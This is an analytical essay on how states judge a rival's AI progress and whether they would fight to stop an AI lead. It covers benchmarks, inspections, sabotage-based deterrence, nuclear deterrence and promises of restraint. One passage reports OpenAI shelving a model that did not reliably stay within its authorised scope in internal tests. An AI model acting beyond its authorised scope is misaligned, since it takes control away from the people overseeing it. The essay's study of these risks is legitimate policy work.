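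Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. A rival can then run the model on its own machines and remove its safeguards. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American analysts can examine those models more closely than Chinese analysts can examine closed American ones. A series of releases also shows how fast a developer has been improving, which suggests how fast it will improve if the past is a fair guide.

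**Benchmark gaps.** Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. The report also gives ratings from Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. That is a small lead in answering the public's questions, but the lead in writing cyberattacks could still be large.

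The score also depends on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. An intelligence agency that knew only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the model, and neither shows how it would perform in a war.

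A gap measured in months is no easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that METR's measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a country six months behind has models that can handle tasks a little over half as long as its rival's can. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates a doubling about every four months. At that faster rate, the same six-month lag would mean tasks less than two-fifths as long. The difference in capability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

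Tests also stop working as models improve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. METR's tests could not reliably distinguish such a model from one that could handle a week's work. Stanford HAI describes a broader pattern in which models reach top scores within months on tests meant to be hard for years. Benchmarks therefore reveal least about the most capable systems, which are the ones a lagging state most needs to understand.

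### Signs that stay inside the laboratory

**Algorithmic progress.** Better training methods let a developer get more from the same chips. Suppose a rival correctly observes that the leading state has doubled its computing power. The leading state's effective resources have tripled if its methods have become one and a half times as efficient, but have grown eightfold if its methods have become four times as efficient. The rival cannot use satellite photographs to determine which has happened.

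Arnold therefore argues that algorithms, model designs and efficient uses of data deserve as much attention as chips, computing power and data centres. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than comparable American systems and surprised senior American officials. DeepSeek eventually revealed its advance by releasing the model, but a government could keep a similar discovery secret and leave its rival without warning.

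A rival can also learn less about the leader's rate of progress from a single discovery than from a steady record of discoveries. A discovery can improve a model once without changing the rate of improvement, or it can open a line of research that makes later gains easier. Even the laboratory that made the discovery may not know which has happened until it tries to build on it.

**Unreleased models.** The gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one is evidence of both the developer's strength and its trajectory, because today's internal model may be next year's product. Outsiders seldom know how large the gap is. A delay may mean that the developer has little to release, or that it is holding back a strong model. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October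 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A lagging state that counted only public releases would have mistaken the delay for a pause in progress.

**AI doing AI research.** Progress could accelerate if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, so measures of this shift are the most direct public evidence about the trajectory of progress. Nearly all of these measures come from the developers. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models lead under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Anthropic also reports that Claude writes more than 80 per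 cent of the code the company adds to its products and systems.

Neither percentage measures how much faster research is going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how fast the whole process can go. If writing code had taken 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, research would go at most 1.67 times as fast. Raising the share of code that AI writes from 80 to 100 per cent might then matter less than a small improvement in how AI reviews it.

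An independent test had less impressive results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases and used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it doesn't refute the developers' figures. It does suggest that AI agents may be able to do the work of research before they can reach sound conclusions.

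Companies that want to attract investment have a reason to describe AI progress as fast. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI when its rival feels insecure about it. He adds that the American government has relatively little influence over how AI is described, compared with companies and individuals seeking investment. A lagging state may therefore hear a leading state's companies predict that AI will transform the world while its diplomats say there is nothing to fear. The companies are probably exaggerating, but a cautious defence ministry can't assume that they are.

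A government that relied only on public evidence would thus know a lot about its rival's computing capacity, something about the rival's current models, and rather little about how fast those models will improve. In the threshold example, whether the lagging state attacks depends on what it believes about growth, and outsiders are least able to verify the signs that would change this belief most.

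### Is progress too hard to observe?

Arnold raised these difficulties as an objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. His argument also applies to any other policy that requires rivals to judge each other's progress correctly. A state could mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance and attack without cause, or notice a real bid too late to stop it.

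Arnold argues that speed, as well as weak proxies, could make an AI lead hard to judge. If the last steps to superintelligence took days, a rival would have no time to confirm what it saw. It would have to either wait for better evidence or attack on the evidence it had, and each side would know that the other faced the same choice. In Bas and Coe's model, a government can watch a programme and act when success looks close, but watching would be much less useful if the final stage were very fast.

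Arnold also expects many laboratories and worksites to share the work, which would spread intelligence agencies thin. China may find spying easier than the United States does, because American companies have been slow to secure their secrets, while Chinese firms have closer ties to a government with wide powers of surveillance. If Arnold is right, Beijing may know more about American AI than public sources suggest. American secrecy could then fail to hide the lead and still make official reassurances about it harder to check.

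A spy who can see how advanced the leading state's model is can often steal the methods behind it, so the leading state can't tell whether its rival wants reassurance or a way to catch up. It will tighten its security in either case. It may also spread false evidence that its progress is slow, which would make even genuine evidence of slow progress less convincing.

In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without their proposal. They think the proposal would help because it calls for communication, transparency and verification, which rivals are unlikely to adopt without a threat to back them up.

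They also think Arnold's fears about speed and concealment are overstated. They say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories' security is lax enough for a well-resourced state to obtain their information.

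Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have the better case on finding the main sites, because the largest data centres are growing so big that a wholly hidden programme of the same size is unlikely, but Arnold seems more persuasive on the difficulty of working out what those sites are producing. Even if the problem is common to every AI race, it is no smaller for a government deciding whether its rival is about to pull ahead. Projections of months or years are also weak reassurance, since nobody has seen the process they describe.

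How much a lagging state can learn therefore depends largely on whether rivals can agree on something better than spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Such measures would make a rival's programme easier to observe, but the leading state would first have to allow them.

### When inspection helps the inspector attack

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their arms, given how much they would save. They find the usual answer, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because arming, unlike resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. A state could prove its compliance by giving the other enough access to its territory. States hold back because that access may also reveal where their forces are, how good they are and how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security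 trade-off.

Their model has one state that may arm and another that may respond at a cost, for instance by attacking or by arming in turn. Under a deal, the second state rewards the first for not arming and stops doing so if it catches the first cheating. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the arming state's temptation to cheat. Each attempt reduces its payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ, and success would raise the value of its position from V to W. The left side is the most it can expect to lose by cheating. S is the total a deal saves the two states, τ is the chance per period of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is again the discount factor.

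Suppose the states divide a prize worth 1 in every period and δ is 0.9, so present and future prizes are worth 10 in total. The leading state's position is worth 3 now and would be worth 6 with a new capability. Trying to get the capability uses up 0.1 per period and succeeds with probability 0.1. Without a deal, the lagging state tolerates these attempts and expects to get about 6.47. The attempts waste about 0.53 in all, which a deal would save. Under a deal, the leading state would gain 0.17 by cheating. The chance of detection has to be at least 0.29 for any reward the lagging state would be willing to give to outweigh that gain.

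If spies and satellites can't reach that level, the leading state would have to admit inspectors. But what the inspectors learn might make an attack more rewarding. Without inspections, an attack is worth 6 to the lagging state in this example. The table compares inspections that reveal little besides arming with inspections that also reveal military weaknesses.

| Detection chance per period | Reward needed to prevent cheating | Most the lagging state can keep under the deal | Value of attacking if inspections reveal little else | Value of attacking if they reveal weaknesses |
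|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 6.49 | 6.15 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 6.66 | 6.25 | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 6.79 | 6.45 | 7.80 |

The lagging state prefers the deal at every level of detection if inspections reveal little else, but it prefers to attack at every level if they also reveal the other state's weaknesses. In that case, better detection makes the deal easier to sustain but increases the appeal of an attack even more, so no amount of inspection satisfies both states. In Debs and Monteiro's model, detection above the threshold brings peace, but Coe and Vaynman argue that getting above it can create a new reason for war.

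They find the same difficulty in several periods of history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required, because it feared exposing weaknesses in its forces. France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which the powers could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited arms that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspectors in the rare cases where they thought the trade-off was mild.

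### Data centres and model weights

A rival can find an AI data centre and estimate its size without anyone's permission, as it can with a large warship. Inspectors could also count the chips and perhaps record how much computing went into training. They would see the layout, cooling and power supply too, which would help someone plan a strike. But a rival can already learn some of this from outside, and the sites are hard to defend, so the additional risk may be tolerable. The rival would learn mostly about the leader's capacity, and only indirectly about how its AI is likely to progress.

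Model weights are a much harder case because anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector allowed to examine them closely might steal a lead that took years to build, or find ways to make the system fail in a war. It would be safer to let inspectors question the model on a secured computer inside the leading state and see only the answers. The answers would be evidence of what the tested model can do, but they wouldn't show that it is the best one the state has. They might also expose which of the rival's networks the model can attack.

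Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the general case for pessimism in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues. They build on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is so widely embedded in both sectors that such access would expose far more than the activity under inspection.

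They use this to explain why the IAEA is a poor model for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces because nuclear technology is kept in separate facilities. Verifying a limit on general-purpose AI models would probably require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems, so states would reveal commercial secrets as well as military ones.

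They propose instead to make military AI easier to recognise. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or record how they reach decisions. The cartel could then limit access to advanced military AI to those who adopt these standards. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being excluded from markets. Inspectors could recognise military systems by their markings and would not need to search everything else.

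Under the proposal, a lagging state would learn more about what its rival has deployed than about how fast the rival is growing. A watermark identifies a system as military, but the research that will improve that system may happen in a civilian laboratory, so a state could follow every rule about military hardware and still pull ahead.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposal depends on three assumptions. The leading powers will reach major milestones at nearly the same time, commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs fairly visible, and being first will not give any state a large enough advantage to eliminate its adversaries. They accept that if a secret lead could last long or bring great power, the temptation to cheat might prevent an agreement. OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model only partly fits their assumption about visibility, because the company chose to publish what the model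 had done. A government that feared an attack on its laboratories might have kept both the model and its results secret.

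## Whether a lagging state would fight to stop a known AI lead

A government that is certain its rival is pulling ahead in AI may still decide against attacking. If the rival's government could halt the work, a threat might persuade it to do so, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of visible arming. If the rival couldn't or wouldn't halt the work, the lagging state has to weigh what it will lose by falling behind against what an attack could achieve.

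### A weapons programme or a growing economy

AI resembles a weapons programme when a government controls the laboratories and can order them to stop, and economic growth when companies develop it for profit and the government doesn't want to interfere. The two are hard to separate because the same models serve both purposes. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. A government that wanted to stop only the threatening work would therefore have to stop much of the profitable work too.

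The leading state is harder to deter if it profits while building the new capability. In the earlier example of hidden arming, it spent 0.1 to gain 0.45, and its rival could deter it with at least a 0.78 chance of detecting the arming. Suppose the leading state instead earns 0.05 from selling AI services while it builds. The same formula then gives a threshold of 1.11, which is higher than any probability can be, so the leading state goes ahead even if its rival is sure to notice and attack.

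This result assumes that an attack would take from the leading state only the gain it hoped for. If an attack would take a further 0.2, a detection probability of about 0.77 would again be enough. Threats can therefore work against commercial AI if an attack would do real damage and the government could make its companies stop.

Evidence of what a rival's laboratories are doing helps keep the peace when threats work, because the lagging state doesn't have to attack on suspicion. If threats don't work, the evidence only shows that state how much it is about to lose.

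The United States currently looks closer to the economic case, though largely by choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump says America leads in AI and will keep leading. Abecassis adds that a government may let its companies press on because it fears interfering would ruin its chances of winning. Karl Mueller's chapter of Kreps and colleagues describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled. Someone in Beijing might therefore be able to comply with an American threat, while a Chinese threat would have to persuade a president who has tied his policy to staying ahead.

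### What an attack would have to achieve

If threats fail, the lagging state has to decide whether to carry them out. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period and have a discount factor of 0.9. The lagging state gets 0.7 of the prize today, but its rival's AI lead will reduce that share from the next period on. An attack reduces the lagging state's payoff by 0.2 today. It may also start a nuclear war, which would leave the lagging state with −10 because the war would destroy far more than the states were disputing.

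| Lagging state's share once its rival has the lead | What a successful attack does | Chance that the attack succeeds | Highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, permanently | Stops the lead for good | 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.2, permanently | Stops the lead for good | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.2, permanently | Delays the lead by one period | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.2, for two periods only | Stops the lead for good | 0.5 | 1.4% |
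| 0.65, permanently | Stops the lead for good | 0.5 | 0.2% |

In the top row, peace is worth 2.5 to the lagging state, made up of 0.7 today and 0.2 in every later period. A successful attack is worth 6.8 and a failed one 2.3, so attacking is worth 4.55 on average if no nuclear war follows. The lagging state would therefore accept up to a 14 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the lead is smaller or temporary, or the attack is less effective, it would accept a risk of 2 per cent at most.

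An even chance of stopping an AI programme for good looks optimistic. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotaging the software may not achieve much either. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

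Even a short delay could be worth a lot to a state just behind the leader if the first state to reach some level of AI keeps its advantage permanently. An attack that sets the leader back by a year may let a state six months behind reach that level first, which would help it as much as stopping the lead for good. A state three years behind would only postpone the leader's advantage by a year. A close follower would therefore have more reason to attack than a distant one.

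Covert sabotage is also much easier to justify than open war. In the example, a cyberattack that cost 0.02 and had a one-in-ten chance of delaying a permanent lead by one period would save the lagging state 0.045 on average. It would be worth trying as long as the risk of nuclear war stayed below about 0.2 per cent. Mueller similarly argues that defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed don't deter anyone if the attack costs almost nothing to attempt.

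The leading state can make an attack less attractive by spreading out its data centres, keeping spare capacity, or threatening to retaliate. Mueller notes that it has to pay for most protective measures in advance, and that protecting some sites may only lead the attacker to target others. Retaliation comes after an attack and requires the state to identify the attacker. A missile strike leaves little doubt about who was responsible, but a state may never find out for certain who corrupted its training data or recruited one of its engineers.

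### Fighting to prevent a monopoly or to keep one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of the variables that shape the pressure to attack preventively and applied it to three scenarios. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

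A state with an AGI monopoly may have reason to attack because its relative power will fall once its rival has AGI too. The United States was in the same position between 1945 and 1949. The state may also find attacking easier than its rival did earlier, because it knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. It could also use its own AGI in the attack. In the example, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

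If Burdette and Demelash are right, disclosure could be most dangerous for a state that is about to catch up. If the monopolist saw evidence that the state's programme was a few months from success, it would learn how little time it had left to act.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also imply a serious risk of great-power war. Those reasons are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, a rival that puts its own survival first will not accept losing the race without a response. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the decisive advantage to justify racing but ignores it when predicting how the other side will react. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and a government that expected a smaller or slower shift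 in power would have less reason both to race and to attack.

### Catching up without a war

A lagging state may have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to use more effectively. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy, so spying would make more sense.

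In the example, if spies give the lagging state an even chance of catching up after two periods, and a failed attack doesn't stop the spies, the highest risk of nuclear war the state would accept in the top row falls from 14 per cent to about 7 per cent. If it were sure to catch up in that time, it would accept a risk of at most 1.4 per cent.

A leading state that secures its laboratories protects its lead but removes one of its rival's alternatives to war. Espionage still seems to be an option for now. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage cites RAND research finding that frontier companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also predicts that American projects won't be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical progress.

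A state can also prepare to live with a rival's lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. They wrote it for the country currently ahead, but the reasoning applies at least as well to one that is behind. If better defences would keep the lagging state's share at 0.65 instead of 0.2, it would have almost no reason to fight.

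### Pressure over Taiwan

China could also try to slow an American lead by pressuring Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the world's most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Mueller adds that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its economy or its forces, even if AI had not caused the war.

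*How does uncertainty over a critical asset ...* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, models how AI might affect this three-sided dispute. Its rising power, target state and third party represent China, Taiwan and the United States. The target holds an asset, such as chip production, that may affect the future balance of power between the other two. The rising power makes the target an offer, and the third party may join if war breaks out.

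In the basic version, nobody knows how valuable the asset will be, and only the third party knows how much a war would harm it. The third party may tell its ally the truth in private but not in public, where it has an incentive to influence the rising power. A war involving all three becomes more likely as the asset's expected value rises, but at very high values the rising power prefers to conciliate the others because it has too much to lose from a war.

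The thesis then assumes that only the target knows what the asset is worth. The target rejects any low offer, even if the asset is worth little, because refusing suggests that the asset is worth defending and may draw the third party in. The third party learns to ignore such signals and acts on its earlier beliefs. War becomes more likely, especially if the third party already believed the asset was valuable.

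Feng's thesis is student work, and its results depend on a particular sequence of offers and messages. It also treats the asset as something the rising power can gain by force, although a war might wreck the factories or cut them off from foreign suppliers. The thesis adds a third state, Taiwan, which has its own reason to exaggerate. Taiwan would benefit if Washington believed Taiwanese chips were militarily important, whether or not they were, so Washington can't take Taiwan's assessment at face value.

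### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat AI more like a weapons programme. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they want to turn that expectation into a deterrent through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal Arnold criticised. As Abecassis describes it, a state would begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in stages would give the rival chances to back down.

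Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Condition | Abecassis's doubt |
|---|---|
| A state can't get what it wants without crossing a red line | AI speeds up research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
| Its rival can monitor the line | Even developers can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government sees less than they do |
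| The rival can explain clearly where the line is | Dangerous and ordinary capabilities improve together |
| The rival has the means to carry out its threat | Sabotage would probably slow a programme, not stop it |
| It has the will to do so | Open attacks would bring diplomatic costs and could escalate |
| The threatened loss outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
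| The threatened state responds to costs and benefits | Fear of losing could make leaders take risks they would normally avoid |

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that a state that waited for this stage would be reacting as late as possible, and might not have the months that Hendrycks expects.

Abecassis also finds the argument about inspection circular. The proposal's supporters say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But if a state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line, threatening to respond when it does gives the state little leverage. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as the rival's other industries, but he considers that a form of blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

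Abecassis's most important objection is about the kind of deterrence involved. A state can deter by denial, which convinces its rival that an attempt will fail, or by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success wouldn't be worthwhile. Denial usually carries less risk of escalation. Since sabotage would probably only delay a programme, he expects states to fall back on punishment, including attacks unrelated to AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* agrees that the threat isn't credible, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

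Disclosure would help with only some of these difficulties. If the leading state opened its laboratories, its rival could monitor whether it had crossed the line and might find the line easier to define. But the rival would still have to attack a nuclear-armed country, and the attack might delay that country's AI development by only a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are hard to hide, but a rival that can find a data centre may still be unable to disable it for long.

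Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States could see a violation sooner and would have more time to respond. But this would delay many of AI's benefits, and governments that want those benefits may refuse. He also asks why states aren't already sabotaging each other's AI programmes, apart from imposing export controls. They may not yet be frightened enough, or some sabotage may have stayed secret.

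### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A lagging state with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's AI lead if those weapons would still protect it. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that they would, because a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States or China. On this view, a country that became enormously rich through AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

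To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's arsenal in a single attack or build an almost perfect defence. A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the attack's chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, move its forces at random or hide weapons in new places.

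Even with a perfect missile shield in place, a threatened state could deliver nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle small devices into its rival's territory. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. If he is right, a lead is unlikely to cut a nuclear-armed state's share permanently from 0.7 to 0.2, and the bottom row of the table, where the share falls to 0.65, is a better guide to what such a state would do.

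Fearon allows for smaller advantages. China might use AI to find and hit American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, or one side might temporarily be able to disable the other's military communications. He also accepts that attempts to restore deterrence would carry risks of their own, and that fear of a first strike could matter in an intense crisis. He sets aside more extreme possibilities, such as AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, because he sees no useful policy against them. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

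Fearon's argument about a disarming attack seems persuasive if the opponent is alert and has had time to prepare. But hiding weapons, building decoys and isolating command systems from outside networks could take years, and a state that found out late about a large lead might be exposed in the meantime. Early disclosure could therefore reduce the risk of war by giving the lagging state time to protect its arsenal. Bas and Coe leave out this reason for openness when they advise hiding coming shifts.

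### Speed and clarity

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more visible race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close a rival is. States that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while knowing little about each other's capabilities and intentions.

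Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to work out how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions before imposing either. She imagines separate national systems that share some assumptions and testing methods without exposing national secrets. For this to work, governments would need to see at least benchmark results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She concedes that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might be worse off.

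Revealing each state's AI progress remedies an information problem. If two governments each wrongly believe the other is about to pull ahead, accurate information will calm them both. But if one of them really is about to pull ahead, the same information gives the other a reason to act now. The danger is greater if the lead grows quickly, since in Powell's model the same shift in power is more dangerous when it comes in a single step.

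Brundage thinks the problem is speed. He expects competition to push companies and governments into cutting corners on safety, and he lists a war to stop a rival's progress among the likely crises. American and Soviet strategists had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to set up ways of talking to each other, but he argues that AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear arsenal might feel it had to attack before the evidence was complete.

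Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage, also writing in 2025, predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. His timetable would leave little time to build the shared systems she relies on, so a pace she would regard as quick could seem slow to him.

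Brundage would keep the threat of force, but only to enforce agreed safety and security standards in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a strike caused by fear of a rival's progress, because both sides would know in advance what would bring a response. Such standards would make AI a little more like a visible weapons programme, which a threat can deter.

### When disbelief ends

The calculations so far assume that a government takes the AI lead seriously. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many don't. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Such leaders seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. Scepticism may restrain China in particular. According to IAPS, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language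 models will scale up to superintelligence.

In the example, doubt about the lead can keep the lagging state from attacking. Suppose it isn't sure that the permanent drop from 0.7 to 0.2 will happen, and that an attack would have an even chance of stopping the drop for good but carry a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. It would attack only if it thought the lead was at least 23 per cent likely to be real. If the risk of nuclear war were 5 per cent, it would need to be about 44 per cent sure. In either case, a demonstration that raised its estimate from 10 to 50 per cent would lead it to attack when it would otherwise have stayed at peace.

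Rendall and colleagues think such a demonstration could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. A rival that could see this happening might risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They seem right about the motive, but it is less certain that the rival would have the opportunity. By the time rapid self-improvement was obvious from outside, an attack might no longer be able to stop it. The danger could be greatest a little earlier, when the evidence was strong enough to alarm a government and there still seemed to be time to act.

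Mueller also thinks that leaders' expectations matter more for deterrence than the real rate of AI progress, though he doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a government may still attack because it fears that AI can. The RAND study by Burdette and Demelash links the odds of a preventive attack to what leaders believe, and the newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in this for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI may become, which might give leaders a motive for war, or they can say little and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Most people would immediately choose to inform leaders, but Import AI doesn't think the case for doing so is airtight.

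### What players do in AI-race games

Some researchers study these choices with formal games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a report for RAND, model the race as a choice between accelerating AGI development and holding back. Each state weighs the benefits of being first against risks that include losing control of the AI, misuse by non-experts and war between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of such games. The last adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, which Root finds could create conditions for cooperation. These models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but they can't determine what payoffs real governments have in mind.

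Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game usually played by four teams, some representing governments such as China and the United States. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying what the game calls "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has been rising.

Abecassis has seen a different pattern in two other tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether, though he calls this a limited sample.

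These games are better at revealing options that planners may have overlooked than at estimating how likely governments are to choose them. Players can order a strike without killing anyone, and the organisers decide in advance how well sabotage works. The players also know from the start that the game is about transformative AI, so they lack the disbelief that, according to Rendall and colleagues, may be holding real governments back.

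## What a leading state could promise, and who would believe it

A government that no longer doubts its rival's AI lead gains little from further proof. It fears what the rival will choose to do once nobody can stop it, and more test results would only show what the rival can do. To reassure that government, the leading state has to change what it will later want or be able to do.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out how the United States might do this. By restraint they mean deciding not to threaten a rival's survival, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States would not have to give up its lead. Patell and Guest think a decisive strategic advantage may not be possible, and they recommend considering restraint for America's own sake, because a war with a near-equal would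 be very damaging even if America won. At points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

### Why a promise made today may not last

Patell and Guest's "power shift problem" is that evidence of how a government behaves today may mean little after a huge gain in power, since it may behave well only because other states can punish it. Penalties can also come to matter less. If a state deposits assets worth a tenth of its economy as a guarantee, and AI then makes that economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only a hundredth of it.

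The "type shift problem" is that a government's aims can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and power may change the ones who stay. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival can't judge from a leader's record how that leader would use one, and may assume the worst.

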